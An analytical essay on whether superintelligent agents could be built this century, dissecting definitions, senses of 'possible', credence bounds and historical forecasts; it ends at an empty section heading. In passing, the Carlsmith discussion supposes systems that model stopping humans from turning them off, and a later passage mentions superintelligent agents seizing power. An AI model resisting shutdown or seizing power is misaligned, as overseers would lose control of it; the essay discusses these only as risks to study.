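# Whether superintelligent agents can be built this century, and how arguments use that claim as a premise

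## The claim and the argument it opens

Superintelligence usually means an intellect, so far hypothetical, that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Writers on artificial intelligence have debated since at least the 1960s whether people can build one, how soon, and what would happen afterwards. Many who argue that people will build one start from the claim that it will be possible. They state this claim in a line, often with a deadline of "this century", and then discuss motives and dangers. In this report, the feasibility premise is the claim that it will be possible to build superintelligent agents within the century. An agent is, roughly, a system that pursues outcomes on its own.

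In a post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk, one writer said that humanity seems likely to build superintelligence, meaning a system that can be described as "wanting" things to happen and that is very good at making them happen. A reader objected that this was anthropomorphism. The reader granted that an atom-by-atom simulation of a living brain would most likely have human wants, but said that AI development was heading somewhere quite different and that machine learning experts disagreed about whether the two would converge. The writer replied that to want things, or to be an agent, is just to bring about specific outcomes robustly and autonomously, and then asked why we are likely to build superintelligent agents.

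The first of the author's two points is that it will be possible to build superintelligent agents this century. The author takes this "as a given" to save time, and claims only that nobody can confidently call it impossible, not that it will be easy.

Point 2, the incentive premise, is that people will have strong incentives to build such agents, and the author does give reasons for this one. They doubt that long training alone is enough to make a system pursue goals ruthlessly. They expect instead that someone will build such an agent on purpose, because a superintelligent agent that wanted what people want would solve nearly all their problems. Its builders might hope to keep up technologically, to defend themselves against other countries or extraterrestrials, or to expand human civilization. The author considers existing systems, which some people call "tool AIs", a poor substitute because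 they need a human's involvement to get anything done, which makes them uncompetitive with a fully autonomous agent.

Even if people can build superintelligent agents, it does not follow that they will. Most people probably want to stay in control, and the author would not be very surprised if humanity held off for a while after gaining the ability. Still, the author puts more than 50% credence (a degree of belief, stated as a probability) on somebody building such an agent pretty soon after it becomes possible, because coordination is difficult and because of the "unilateralist's curse". Under this curse, when many parties could each take a step alone, the one most optimistic about the step decides for everybody. The estimate assumes that people have the ability to build such an agent and does not include the probability that they will gain it.

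The reply that followed accepted point 1 as the less controversial part, and no participant argued for or against it. The disagreement was about point 2. The replier thought people want an AI that does what they want and has no wants of its own. Such an AI would cook a bowl of pasta for a hungry person, whereas an AI that wanted the person to survive would feed them whether they liked it or not. Another answer was that following instructions is not enough when the goal is complex and nobody knows the steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) opens a much longer argument, in six premises, with a claim very similar to point 1.

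Because this premise is accepted so easily, its wording is worth examining. "Superintelligent", "agent", "possible" and "within the century" each have more than one meaning, and the premise needs far more evidence under some meanings than others.

### Superintelligent

Good (1966, usually cited as 1965), a statistician, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument depends on the word "all", because designing machines is an intellectual activity and an ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better at it than people are. It could then design a better machine than itself, and human intelligence would fall far behind in what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

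Later writers tend to quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Carlsmith cites it, the term covers any intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". His earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), required an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in nearly all fields, among them social skills, general wisdom and creative work in science. It could run on one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it did not have to be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual could, they are not intellects and they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific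 community". The two versions can be combined to define a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains of interest.

The definition requires breadth to exclude machines that surpass people only at narrow tasks. As Wilks (2019) explained in a lecture critical of Bostrom, computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains from arithmetic to chess, so a definition that required only superhuman skill at something would already have many instances. Wilks also noted that Bostrom concedes his preliminary definition is vague.

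Chess engines also illustrate why the "virtually" in Bostrom's definition is useful. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces that cannot accomplish anything. A person sees a draw, since Black can keep moving his king back and forth. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, relies heavily on deep search and rates White as clearly winning until somebody plays the moves out. Yet no human would want to bet against such an engine over a whole game. Komodo, another program, beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in November 2020 from two pawns down. A machine with a few blind spots of this kind across all intellectual activities would fail Good's definition on a strict reading but meet Bostrom's. The choice of definition matters to anyone who wants to refute the feasibility premise, because finding one intellectual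 activity at which machines must always trail people would refute it under Good's definition but not under Bostrom's.

Some critics reply that intelligence has too many dimensions for "more intelligent" to mean anything. Carlsmith answers that houses also differ in many dimensions, yet a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. That seems right for large gaps, which are the ones at issue here, but it would not help much in ranking two systems with different strengths and similar overall ability.

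Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but writers use the term loosely. Carlsmith notes that some mean a human level of ability, others a human ability to learn, others a certain way of making systems, and some, he suggests, just "the big AI thing". He complains that the usual contrast between AGI and "narrow AI" confuses what a system can learn to do with what it can already do. His preferred meaning of "human-level AI" is a level of automation at which unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. Surveys of AI researchers define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in nearly the same words. HLMI lies somewhere between AGI and superintelligence, because machines must be better than workers but not greatly better. They must also be cheaper, which neither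 of the other terms requires.

Someone who has shown that AGI is possible must therefore still argue that superintelligence is. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, make this step explicit. They write that humans may create human-level AI this century, and that an intelligence explosion may follow shortly afterwards and lead to systems far more capable than "biological humanity as a whole". This is a stricter standard than Good's or Bostrom's, since both compared the machine with individuals. Carlsmith mentions this stronger concept and finds it unclear, partly because a civilization's abilities change over time.

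### Agent

The LessWrong author defines an agent only by its results, as a system that robustly and autonomously brings about specific outcomes. A discussion on the same forum, *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, similarly describes wanting "in the behaviorist sense" as continually turning back towards a target despite any obstacle. Such definitions avoid the charge of anthropomorphism because they don't refer to an inner life. They also don't specify how long the system must pursue its target. One participant agreed that capable systems would want things in this sense, but doubted that the wants had to be long-run ones, and thought the difference important for how dangerous such systems would be.

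Carlsmith also considers how a system gets its results. He says a system engages in "agentic planning" if it uses models of the world to form plans that serve its objectives, and then carries out those plans. His central example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The person uses a model of which actions cause which outcomes to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria. Carlsmith does not require any particular algorithm, only that the system do something close enough to this for the description to predict its behaviour. He also does not require that the system maximize expected utility, that its objectives be simple or long-term, or that it plan in everything it does.

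A thermostat keeps a room at the chosen temperature as the weather changes, without anyone's help, so by the LessWrong author's wording it is an agent, though a weak one. Carlsmith excludes it, along with bottlecaps, forest fires and balls rolling down hills, because none of these does anything close to planning with a model. Read literally, the results-only definition is too wide. It also covers a forest fire, which quite reliably produces a burnt forest, so the word "superintelligent" has to exclude things like thermostats.

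A chess program passes both tests. It wins reliably without help, and Carlsmith counts AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, as an agentic planner. Agents and machines with superhuman skills therefore already exist, and some machines are both. But nobody has built an agent with superhuman skill at nearly everything.

Carlsmith imagines prompting a model like GPT-3, a text predictor that OpenAI released in 2020, with the information that an excellent business plan follows. The model may well produce one, but that does not make it an agentic planner, because it is not choosing its words in order to promote an objective. Its inability to carry out the plan does not disqualify it, since Carlsmith is willing to count a system that can only answer questions, if it selects its answers in pursuit of some objective. The LessWrong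 author would instead reject this model because a human has to act on the plan before anything happens. The system does not bring about the outcome autonomously, so it is a tool AI.

A coding agent of 2026 is a harder case. It typically consists of a language model inside a program that runs the model in a loop. The user states a task, and the model reads the code, proposes changes, makes them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Under the results-only definition, this system is an agent to the extent that it finishes such tasks unattended, which varies with their length and kind. It probably also qualifies under Carlsmith's definition, because it makes a plan, carries it out and corrects course, and a user can predict its behaviour fairly well by considering what it is trying to do and what it knows about the code. There is some doubt about whether the model weighs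 the consequences of its actions or only imitates people doing so. Carlsmith left the same question open for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft with elaborate long-run strategies, and his definition does not require the answer to be easy to determine. Without the loop, the same language model might only write plans. Carlsmith allows for this, since an agentic planner can consist of many interacting parts that are not agentic planners themselves.

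An agent is a system that reliably and autonomously brings about specific outcomes by making and carrying out plans. This combines the two definitions and excludes both thermostats and unexecuted plans.

Carlsmith's own argument is about a narrower class, APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are good enough to answer certain questions roughly as well as people can, such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, has no strategic awareness because it models only the Go board.

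He set this bar below superintelligence and AGI to avoid overlooking weaker systems that might still be dangerous, and he accepts that some systems above it might not be threatening. A superintelligent agent would almost certainly be an APS system, but an APS system need not be superintelligent, since it could excel at hacking and engineering and be mediocre at most other things. The probability that APS systems become feasible by some date is therefore, if anything, too high an estimate for superintelligent agents by the same date.

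### Possible

Four senses of "possible" tend to run together in these arguments, and each demands more than the one above it in the table.

| Sense | What it takes | An example that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | The description contains no contradiction | A spaceship that outruns light |
| Physical possibility | The laws of nature allow it, whether or not anyone could ever build it | A crewed ship that reaches another star within its crew's lifetime |
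| Technical feasibility | People have the knowledge and means to build it if they choose to | A kilogram of gold from bismuth, by way of a particle accelerator |
| Financial feasibility | Some actor could afford to build it | Apollo 18, a Moon landing that NASA cancelled although it had the rocket |

The LessWrong author's claim that it *will* be possible to build superintelligent agents is most naturally read as a claim about technical feasibility, because it is in the future tense. As far as anyone knows, the laws of nature do not change from one decade to the next, so whatever is physically possible in 2090 is physically possible now. A deadline makes sense only for acquiring the knowledge and the means. Bostrom relies on the same distinction between physical possibility and technical feasibility in his contribution to Edge's *WHAT WILL CHANGE EVERYTHING?* (2009), where he writes of "theoretically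 possible technologies" that people have not developed and that a superintelligence could. Establishing physical possibility removes one obstacle to the feasibility premise, but does not show that human engineers will find the way, or find it in time.

Money complicates the lower half of the table. Carlsmith's phrase "possible and financially feasible" adds a real condition, but for computers there is no sharp line between what is possible and what is financially feasible. Bostrom noted that the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 trillion operations per second, and that engineers could build a somewhat faster one without new technology, for example by doubling the number of chips. The US government had ordered a machine about twice as fast for $94 million. At such prices, Bostrom concluded, even massive extra funding would buy only a modest gain in the short term. If superintelligence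 turns out to need a known method and a great deal of hardware, the year it becomes feasible will depend on the most anyone is willing to spend.

The survey definition of HLMI requires machines to do every task more cheaply than human workers. But a government could conceivably pay for a single superintelligent agent that cost more to run than the staff it replaced. The feasibility premise would then be true even though HLMI, as the surveys define it, had not arrived.

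### Within the century

"Within the century" can mean by the end of 2100, which is 74 years away for a speaker in 2026, or within the next hundred years. The difference hardly matters to someone who expects superintelligent agents in the 2030s, but it matters a good deal to someone who puts most of the probability on later dates or thinks the task will take several generations.

The two readings can set very different deadlines, as Good's forecast shows. He expected somebody to build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, in a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. That left 35 years from 1965, and nobody had built one by the end of 2000. A forecast of "within a hundred years" from the same date would remain open until 2065. Muehlhauser and Salamon also use the calendar, with "this century". Carlsmith avoids the ambiguity by naming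 a year, 2070, which he chose because he and many of his readers should expect to live to see whether he was right. He adds that his main arguments do not depend on any particular date.

Good's forecast also differs from the feasibility premise in being about what people will build, not just what they will be able to build. The premise is true if somebody builds a superintelligent agent before the deadline, but it may also be true if nobody does, because people may have been able to and declined. Bostrom made this point about his own forecasts of computing power, noting that studies of what is physically feasible can show, at best, what will happen if people want it to happen, and can't show when, even where the demand exists.

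Being able to build superintelligent agents is not entirely separate from choosing to build them, however, because the ability comes from research, which people choose to do. Carlsmith allows for this when he writes that, "absent catastrophe, deliberate choice, or other disruption of scientific progress", humans will probably reach a point where they could create such agents if they wanted to. If governments ban superintelligent agents in 2050, when engineers have a working design and the money to carry it out, the feasibility premise is true, but a forecast that somebody will build one by 2100 may well be false. If the ban instead comes in 2030, before anyone knows how to build one, and it covers research and holds until 2100, the premise may be false too, because of the ban rather than the laws of nature.

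## Easy, possible, and not known to be impossible

The LessWrong author defends the feasibility premise only by remarking that nobody can confidently call such agents impossible, which is a much weaker claim than the premise. People who grant the premise may be granting any of five claims, which the table ranks from strongest to weakest. Anyone who accepts one of them should roughly accept those below it, but not necessarily those above.

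| Claim about building superintelligent agents this century | Lowest credence in possibility that fits the claim |
|---|---|
| It will be easy | Close to 100% |
| It will probably be possible | Just over 50% |
| There is a real chance that it will be possible | Enough to affect a decision, perhaps 10% or 20% |
| No one can confidently say that it is impossible | Whatever "confidently" leaves over, perhaps 10%, perhaps 1% |
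| Nobody has proved it impossible | Anything above zero |

In ordinary speech, "possible" covers most of this range. In *Possibility*, an entry in LessWrong's reference pages, Vladimir_Nesov gives the example of telling somebody that it is possible to win the lottery. The statement is true, but the listener will take it to mean that winning is worth hoping for.

*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a public exchange about AI from 1961. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, said that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. He added that he doubted this but still thought it possible. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied to Minsky that people love to talk about future events that one "cannot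 prove will not happen", and called this "good clean fun".

### The floor under the credence

Suppose that being confident of something means having at least 90% credence in it. If nobody is entitled to 90% credence that superintelligent agents will be impossible this century, then everybody should have more than 10% credence that they will be possible, since the two credences add up to 100%. This 10% is only a lower bound, so it is consistent with a credence of 11% or 99%.

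Nobody can build what it is not possible to build, so the probability that somebody builds a superintelligent agent is a product of two factors:

P(built) = P(possible) × P(built given possible)

The LessWrong author put the second factor at more than 50%. If it is 60% and the first factor is at least 10%, their product is at least 6%. Both lower bounds depend heavily on what "confident" means.

| Credence that counts as "confident" | Floor for P(possible) | Floor for P(built), if the second factor is 60% |
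|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 12% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% |
| 95% | 5% | 3% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.6% |

If there is a 60% chance that somebody would build such an agent if it were possible, then P(possible) must be greater than 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 83%, to conclude that somebody will more likely than not build one. If that chance is 90%, the threshold falls to about 56%, and if it is 50% or less, even certainty that such an agent is possible is not enough. The claim that no one can confidently say "impossible" supports a P(possible) of only 10%, which is far below both thresholds.

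Still, 6% can be enough for some purposes. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalls a conversation at Columbia University in early 1939 about whether splitting uranium could start a chain reaction, and so perhaps make a bomb. The physicist Enrico Fermi had said "Nuts!" to the idea. When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked why, Fermi said it was a remote possibility, which he put at 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. According to Szilard, he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Neither Rabi's answer nor Szilard's precautions depended on a chain reaction being more likely than not.

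Some people would reject even the 10%, because they don't accept that the two credences must add up to 100%. Possibility theory, an alternative to probability theory, does not require this. *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) compares a statistician who gives a coin even odds after a hundred flips with a pundit who gives even odds for a match between two obscure teams that have never met. Probability theory represents the two forecasts identically, but possibility theory marks the pundit's as coming from a lack of evidence. It also treats the possibility of an outcome as an upper bound on its probability, so a person who knows of nothing that rules out superintelligent agents would have an upper bound near 100% and no lower bound.

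This seems a fair description of what someone can justifiably believe without knowing more, but it does not help much with decisions. A government deciding whether to fund precautions will act as though the probability were either high enough to justify them or too low. Carlsmith similarly says that people who care about the future express "bets" about it through their actions, even if they never make a forecast.

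### "Weirdly confident"

Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 65% that it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems before 2070. He can imagine going somewhat lower, but anything under about 10% seems to him "weirdly confident". Someone who puts the probability at 5% is 95% sure that half a century of research, by every company and government that tries, will not make building these systems possible and financially feasible. Carlsmith grants that such forecasts are difficult, but denies that this justifies assuming a very low probability, or behaving as if it were very low without saying so.

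Carlsmith's 10% matches the floor worked out above, but that floor follows from a definition of "confident", whereas his is a judgement about the evidence. He mentions research by Open Philanthropy, the funder that published his report, along with expert and public forecasts. His figure is also for APS systems rather than superintelligent agents. Superintelligent agents are harder to build, but the feasibility premise allows another thirty years, so a person who accepts his floor would have to work out a new one for them.

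Difficulty alone can't justify a floor as high as 10%. Nobody can disprove the claim that superintelligent agents will first become possible in 2057, and it is at least as hard to forecast as Carlsmith's question. The same is true of the claims for 2056, 2058 and every other year left in the century. Only one of these claims can be true, so no more than nine of them can each have a probability above 10%. A person can therefore be more than 90% confident that a claim is false without being close to disproving it. For the same reason, the bottom row of the first table does not imply the row above it.

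Human error is a better reason to set a floor on credence that superintelligent agents are possible. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that experts have made mistakes and that a rational decision-maker should allow for more. Suppose someone has an argument that superintelligent agents are impossible. Arguments of this kind are wrong 20% of the time, and if this one is wrong, there is a 50% chance that such agents are possible. The person should then have at least 10% credence that they are possible, however convincing the argument feels. If such arguments are wrong only 2% of the time, the floor is 1%. People who are certain that AI will succeed should lower their credence for the same reason.

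The remaining support for a floor has to come from evidence about AI itself, such as the existence of brains and the rate at which machines improve. If that evidence is even moderately good, Carlsmith's remark seems right, because a person would need a strong opposing argument to go below 10%. However, neither 10% nor his own 65% is close to a prediction, and 65% multiplied by 60% is only 39%.

### Ignorance and the burden of proof

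Arguing that something is true because nobody has shown it to be false is what logicians call the fallacy of arguing from ignorance. Moving from "no one can confidently say that it is impossible" to "it will be possible" commits this fallacy. The first statement is fine on its own, because it is only a claim about how little anyone knows. Sceptics make the same mistake when they argue that building superintelligent agents this century will not be possible because nobody has shown how to do it.

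A failure to find something can be evidence that it does not exist, if people have looked where it would be. Suppose someone starts with even odds that some fatal obstacle to superintelligent agents exists, and thinks that researchers would have had a 30% chance of finding it by now if it did. Their failure to find one lowers the probability of an obstacle from 50% to about 41%. If they would have had a 90% chance, the probability falls to about 9%. The 30% figure seems more realistic, since some obstacles might become visible only to engineers who had nearly built such an agent.

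Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, studies a related kind of reasoning in debates about nanotechnology. He defines a mere possibility argument as one that draws a conclusion from the mere possibility that an action A will have some consequence B. In the negative version, nobody should do A because it can lead to B, and B should not happen. In the positive version, A is recommended because B would be good.

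Hansson does not think such arguments are always bad. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when somebody warns him that it could be loaded. He should heed the warning, even though there is no reason to think the pistol is loaded. Hansson finds it much less persuasive to say that researchers should stop developing tiny devices that carry drugs to an organ because the devices might turn out to be poisonous after years of use. The visitor gives up nothing by putting the pistol down, but stopping the research could deprive patients of devices that cure diseases better than existing treatments.

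There is no end to mere possibilities. Almost any action, for example, could provoke a conflict that ends in war. Hansson therefore proposes two tests. The test of alternative effects is whether an opposite effect is at least as plausible and important. Brain implants that could control people's behaviour, for instance, might also help disabled people to move. The test of alternative causes is whether the effect would be just as plausible without the supposed cause. Some critics feared a "nano divide" between people with and without access to nanotechnology, but any useful new technology could create such a divide.

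Superintelligent agents might seize power, and they might also solve nearly all of humanity's problems, as the LessWrong author hopes. If both are mere possibilities, neither settles whether anyone should build such agents. But both depend on the feasibility premise, so even after the test of alternative effects, people have good reason to care whether the premise is true. The idea behind the other test raises a stronger objection to the premise. Hansson reports that leading cryonics companies predict that frozen corpses will be revived with nanotechnology, and nobody can rule that out either. If the only argument for the premise is that nobody can rule it out, there is no reason to pay more attention to superintelligence than to cryonics.

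The answer is to make a more specific claim, as people often do. In one of Hansson's examples, a speaker warns that cigarettes "can" kill, hears that the newspapers say the same about eggs and milk, and replies that about half of smokers die early from smoking, so the argument no longer rests on a mere possibility. Hansson also designed his tests so that nobody could use a mere possibility to override known probabilities. In *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (2011), he makes the tests part of a longer procedure. One looks for possibilities that point in different directions, uses science to refute some and sharpen others, and applies the two tests. One then judges how serious the remaining possibilities are by their novelty, their lack of limits in space and time, and their interference with complex systems, and looks for a course of action that will be defensible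 in retrospect. Superintelligent agents would score very high on novelty and lack of limits, but a possibility must survive the scientific evaluation before its seriousness counts.

Philosophers disagree about how much support a speculative scenario needs before it deserves attention. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, holds that unrealistic scenarios are hard to justify in applied ethics and can do harm by drawing attention away from urgent problems. This puts the burden of justification on whoever introduces the scenario. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of becoming possible will reply that calling it "unrealistic" assumes what the sceptic ought to prove. Betz, in *What's the worst case?*, discusses the methodology of what he calls possibilistic prediction, which needs a rule for deciding what counts as possible. A lenient rule admits every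 scenario that nobody has refuted, while a strict one shifts the burden of proof to a scenario's supporters by admitting it only if somebody has shown that it is consistent with existing knowledge.

Because the lenient rule excludes little, it is useful for listing things to investigate but a poor guide to what will happen. In practice, the burden of proof depends on the conclusion. Someone who says that people will probably build superintelligent agents needs to justify a credence of around 83%, or whatever the second factor requires, while someone who says that governments can ignore the matter needs to justify a very low one.

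### Failed predictions on both sides

How often experts are wrong about impossibility is partly a historical question. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's first law says that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible, and very probably wrong when he calls it impossible. People who quote the law are often thinking of Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a decade before the first nuclear reactor.

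Rutherford was more careful than the story suggests. He was speaking of what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge", as quoted in *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986). Those means were machines that fired protons at atoms. So few protons hit a nucleus that the machines used far more energy than they released. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts the rate at about one direct hit in a million tries, and notes that Einstein and Niels Bohr shared Rutherford's doubts. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) describes his remark as perfectly reasonable, and compares the method to running an engine on antimatter made in a particle accelerator.

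Other accounts soon dropped Rutherford's qualifications. Two days after the speech, Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) in New Zealand reported that experiments had proved hopes for atomic power to be moonshine. In an interview for Web of Stories, the physicist Edward Teller remembered Rutherford calling people who believed in atomic power complete fools and saying that it would never happen. Rutherford may well have been more pessimistic than his careful sentence suggested, however. In a biography that the editors cite in Szilard's recollections, Rutherford says that people are not likely ever to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use.

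Szilard read about the speech in the newspapers. He later recalled that he was crossing a London street soon afterwards when he thought of a different method. If some element split when it absorbed one neutron and gave off two, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. He did not know of any such element. He suspected beryllium because of a published mass that turned out to be wrong, and later tested indium, which did not work either. On 21 December 1938, five years after he had the idea, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. A few weeks later he heard that the chemist Otto Hahn had split uranium, and he cancelled the withdrawal. If uranium had behaved like indium, few people would now remember Szilard's idea, and Rutherford's remark would seem like common sense.

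Opponents of AI forecasts often cite Herbert Simon, another founder of AI research. RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) quotes him as writing in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Muehlhauser traces the sentence to 1960 and notes that Simon was describing what would be technologically possible. Economically, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as handling rough surroundings and dealing with others face to face. His forecast was a claim about technical feasibility with a deadline, much like the feasibility premise, and it failed. He had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years. Good revised his dates over time. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for a machine that would set off explosive progress in science, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent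 machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

Sceptics of the time also made mistakes, or at least wrote things that later looked wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Muehlhauser, who expected to find Dreyfus unimpressive, concluded after reading him that he had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s. But Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed with those methods. Like Rutherford, he had a good case against one approach, but it did not rule out others.

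Physicists have been promising energy from fusion for even longer. Badash and colleagues quote a 1922 lecture in which Francis Aston said that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades, but those decades passed without a working fusion power station. Fusion was physically possible all along, since it powers the Sun, and hydrogen bombs had released its energy on Earth since 1952. This history doesn't refute Clarke's law, because a scientist who calls something possible without giving a date could still turn out to be right. The feasibility premise includes a date, so the law offers it little support.

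Counting such stories can't settle the matter, because people are more likely to remember mistaken predictions than correct ones. A scientist who correctly says that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine gives later writers no story to tell. Suppose that eminent scientists call 100 things impossible and are right about 90 of them. If later generations remember 80% of the mistakes but only 2% of the correct statements, they will remember eight mistakes and about two correct statements, and Clarke's law will seem true even though the scientists were usually right.

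The story of Fermi's 10% has the same defect. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, retells it in an argument about AI, and the story is worth retelling because the chain reaction worked. If Fermi's estimate was sound, nine similar possibilities came to nothing for every one that succeeded, and nobody tells stories about those nine. Many hopes for atomic energy have also been forgotten. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycle lamps.

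In AI, people remember the failed optimists, sometimes unfairly. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found plain errors elsewhere in the article. Muehlhauser also examined a collection of 65 published AI forecasts and found that about 70% came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. He warns that the collection may be heavily biased because its compilers found the forecasts that were easy for them to find. Most early publications in the field contained no forecast, and researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write one.

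Muehlhauser also asked what he would have believed in the 1960s. He might very well have shared the hopes of optimists such as Simon and Minsky if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly with them. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Pierce and with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, though he can't be sure because he knows what happened next. Shannon argued in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer from any that existed, one in which groups of components worked together and no single component had a simple job. A reader could assess that argument without knowing how often eminent scientists are wrong.

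## Arguments that superintelligence is physically possible

Arguments for superintelligence also deserve assessment on their merits. The philosopher David Chalmers arranged one as a series of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls a system "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" if it is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. IEET, an institute concerned with emerging technologies, published a complaint that Chalmers refused to define these terms in a talk, but the definitions are in the paper. The argument runs:

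1. People will create AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems (people or machines) from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples are a nuclear war, a ban and a lack of interest. A lack of ability is not a defeater. If it were, the conclusion would be the nearly trivial claim that AI++ will exist unless something prevents it.

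This makes the argument nearly an argument for the feasibility premise, but with a later deadline. Saying that people will create something unless they decide not to or a disaster stops them is nearly the same as saying that they will be able to create it. But the argument doesn't mention agents. Chalmers considers systems that answer questions and have no goals of their own, but he expects autonomous ones to appear eventually, if only because people will emulate human brains. An emulated person could plan as people do, and carry out those plans if it had the means to act.

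### Copying the brain

Chalmers's first argument for AI is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that the emulation would be AI. He defines a machine as a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour approximately.

Some critics deny that a computer could emulate a brain. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that AI need not be an ordinary computer, and that if brains exploit such processes, engineers might build devices that exploit them too. Others, such as the philosopher John Searle, say that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but he sets the question aside by measuring intelligence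 only by behaviour, because a system that acted superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. The remaining critics believe something nonphysical helps control the brain. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but doesn't regard the matter as settled.

If the brain is a physical system, human-level intelligence is physically possible, since billions of examples exist. That doesn't mean anyone can copy a brain in practice. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, illustrates this with Niagara Falls. The exact arrangement of the water over the last ten minutes is physically possible, because it just happened, but people may never be able to reproduce it. They would have to know where all the water was and put it there, and tiny errors would soon grow into large ones.

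Copying a particular person, with all their memories, might be like reproducing Niagara Falls drop by drop. Chalmers's argument requires much less. An emulation only has to think about as well as a person does, just as a builder can make a waterfall without controlling where each drop goes. AI Impacts similarly concludes that the difficulties with Niagara don't seem to apply to superhuman intelligence. But somebody still has to find out which details of the brain matter and measure them, and Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone can model a brain well enough. Chalmers's claim that physical processes can in principle be simulated as closely as one likes does not settle whether this can be done. He also cites the steady progress of biology and computing, which is more relevant but does little to show when emulation will be possible.

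Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies, objected that the brain might be too complex to emulate within the time allowed. *The Singularity* (2012), Chalmers's reply to 26 commentaries on his earlier paper of the same name, gives a rough timetable. He expects that people will be able to simulate brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allows another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's architecture, and a third for the body and its surroundings. On these assumptions, which he calls conservative, emulation could take until about 2300.

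Even a perfect copy of one brain would not meet every definition of human-level AI because, as AI Impacts points out, no single person can do every task as well as the person who does it best. A brain may have room only for the knowledge that one career requires. If so, a machine that could do any job would have to store far more than a brain does, and might cost far more. The whole human population is a better existence proof, because it can do every task that people can do, at the cost of one person's labour for each task. If a machine needed the equivalent of 1,000 brains to cover every occupation, it would cost 1,000 times as much as a machine equivalent to one brain. But if it did 1,000 jobs at once, each job would cost no more than it would on the one-brain machine.

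A single human brain is enough evidence that Chalmers's "AI" is physically possible, because such a system has to match only an average human. HLMI requires more evidence, because it has to do every task more cheaply than human workers. A superintelligent system could be expensive, but it would need to do everything the whole population can do, with much more skill.

### Evolution as a precedent

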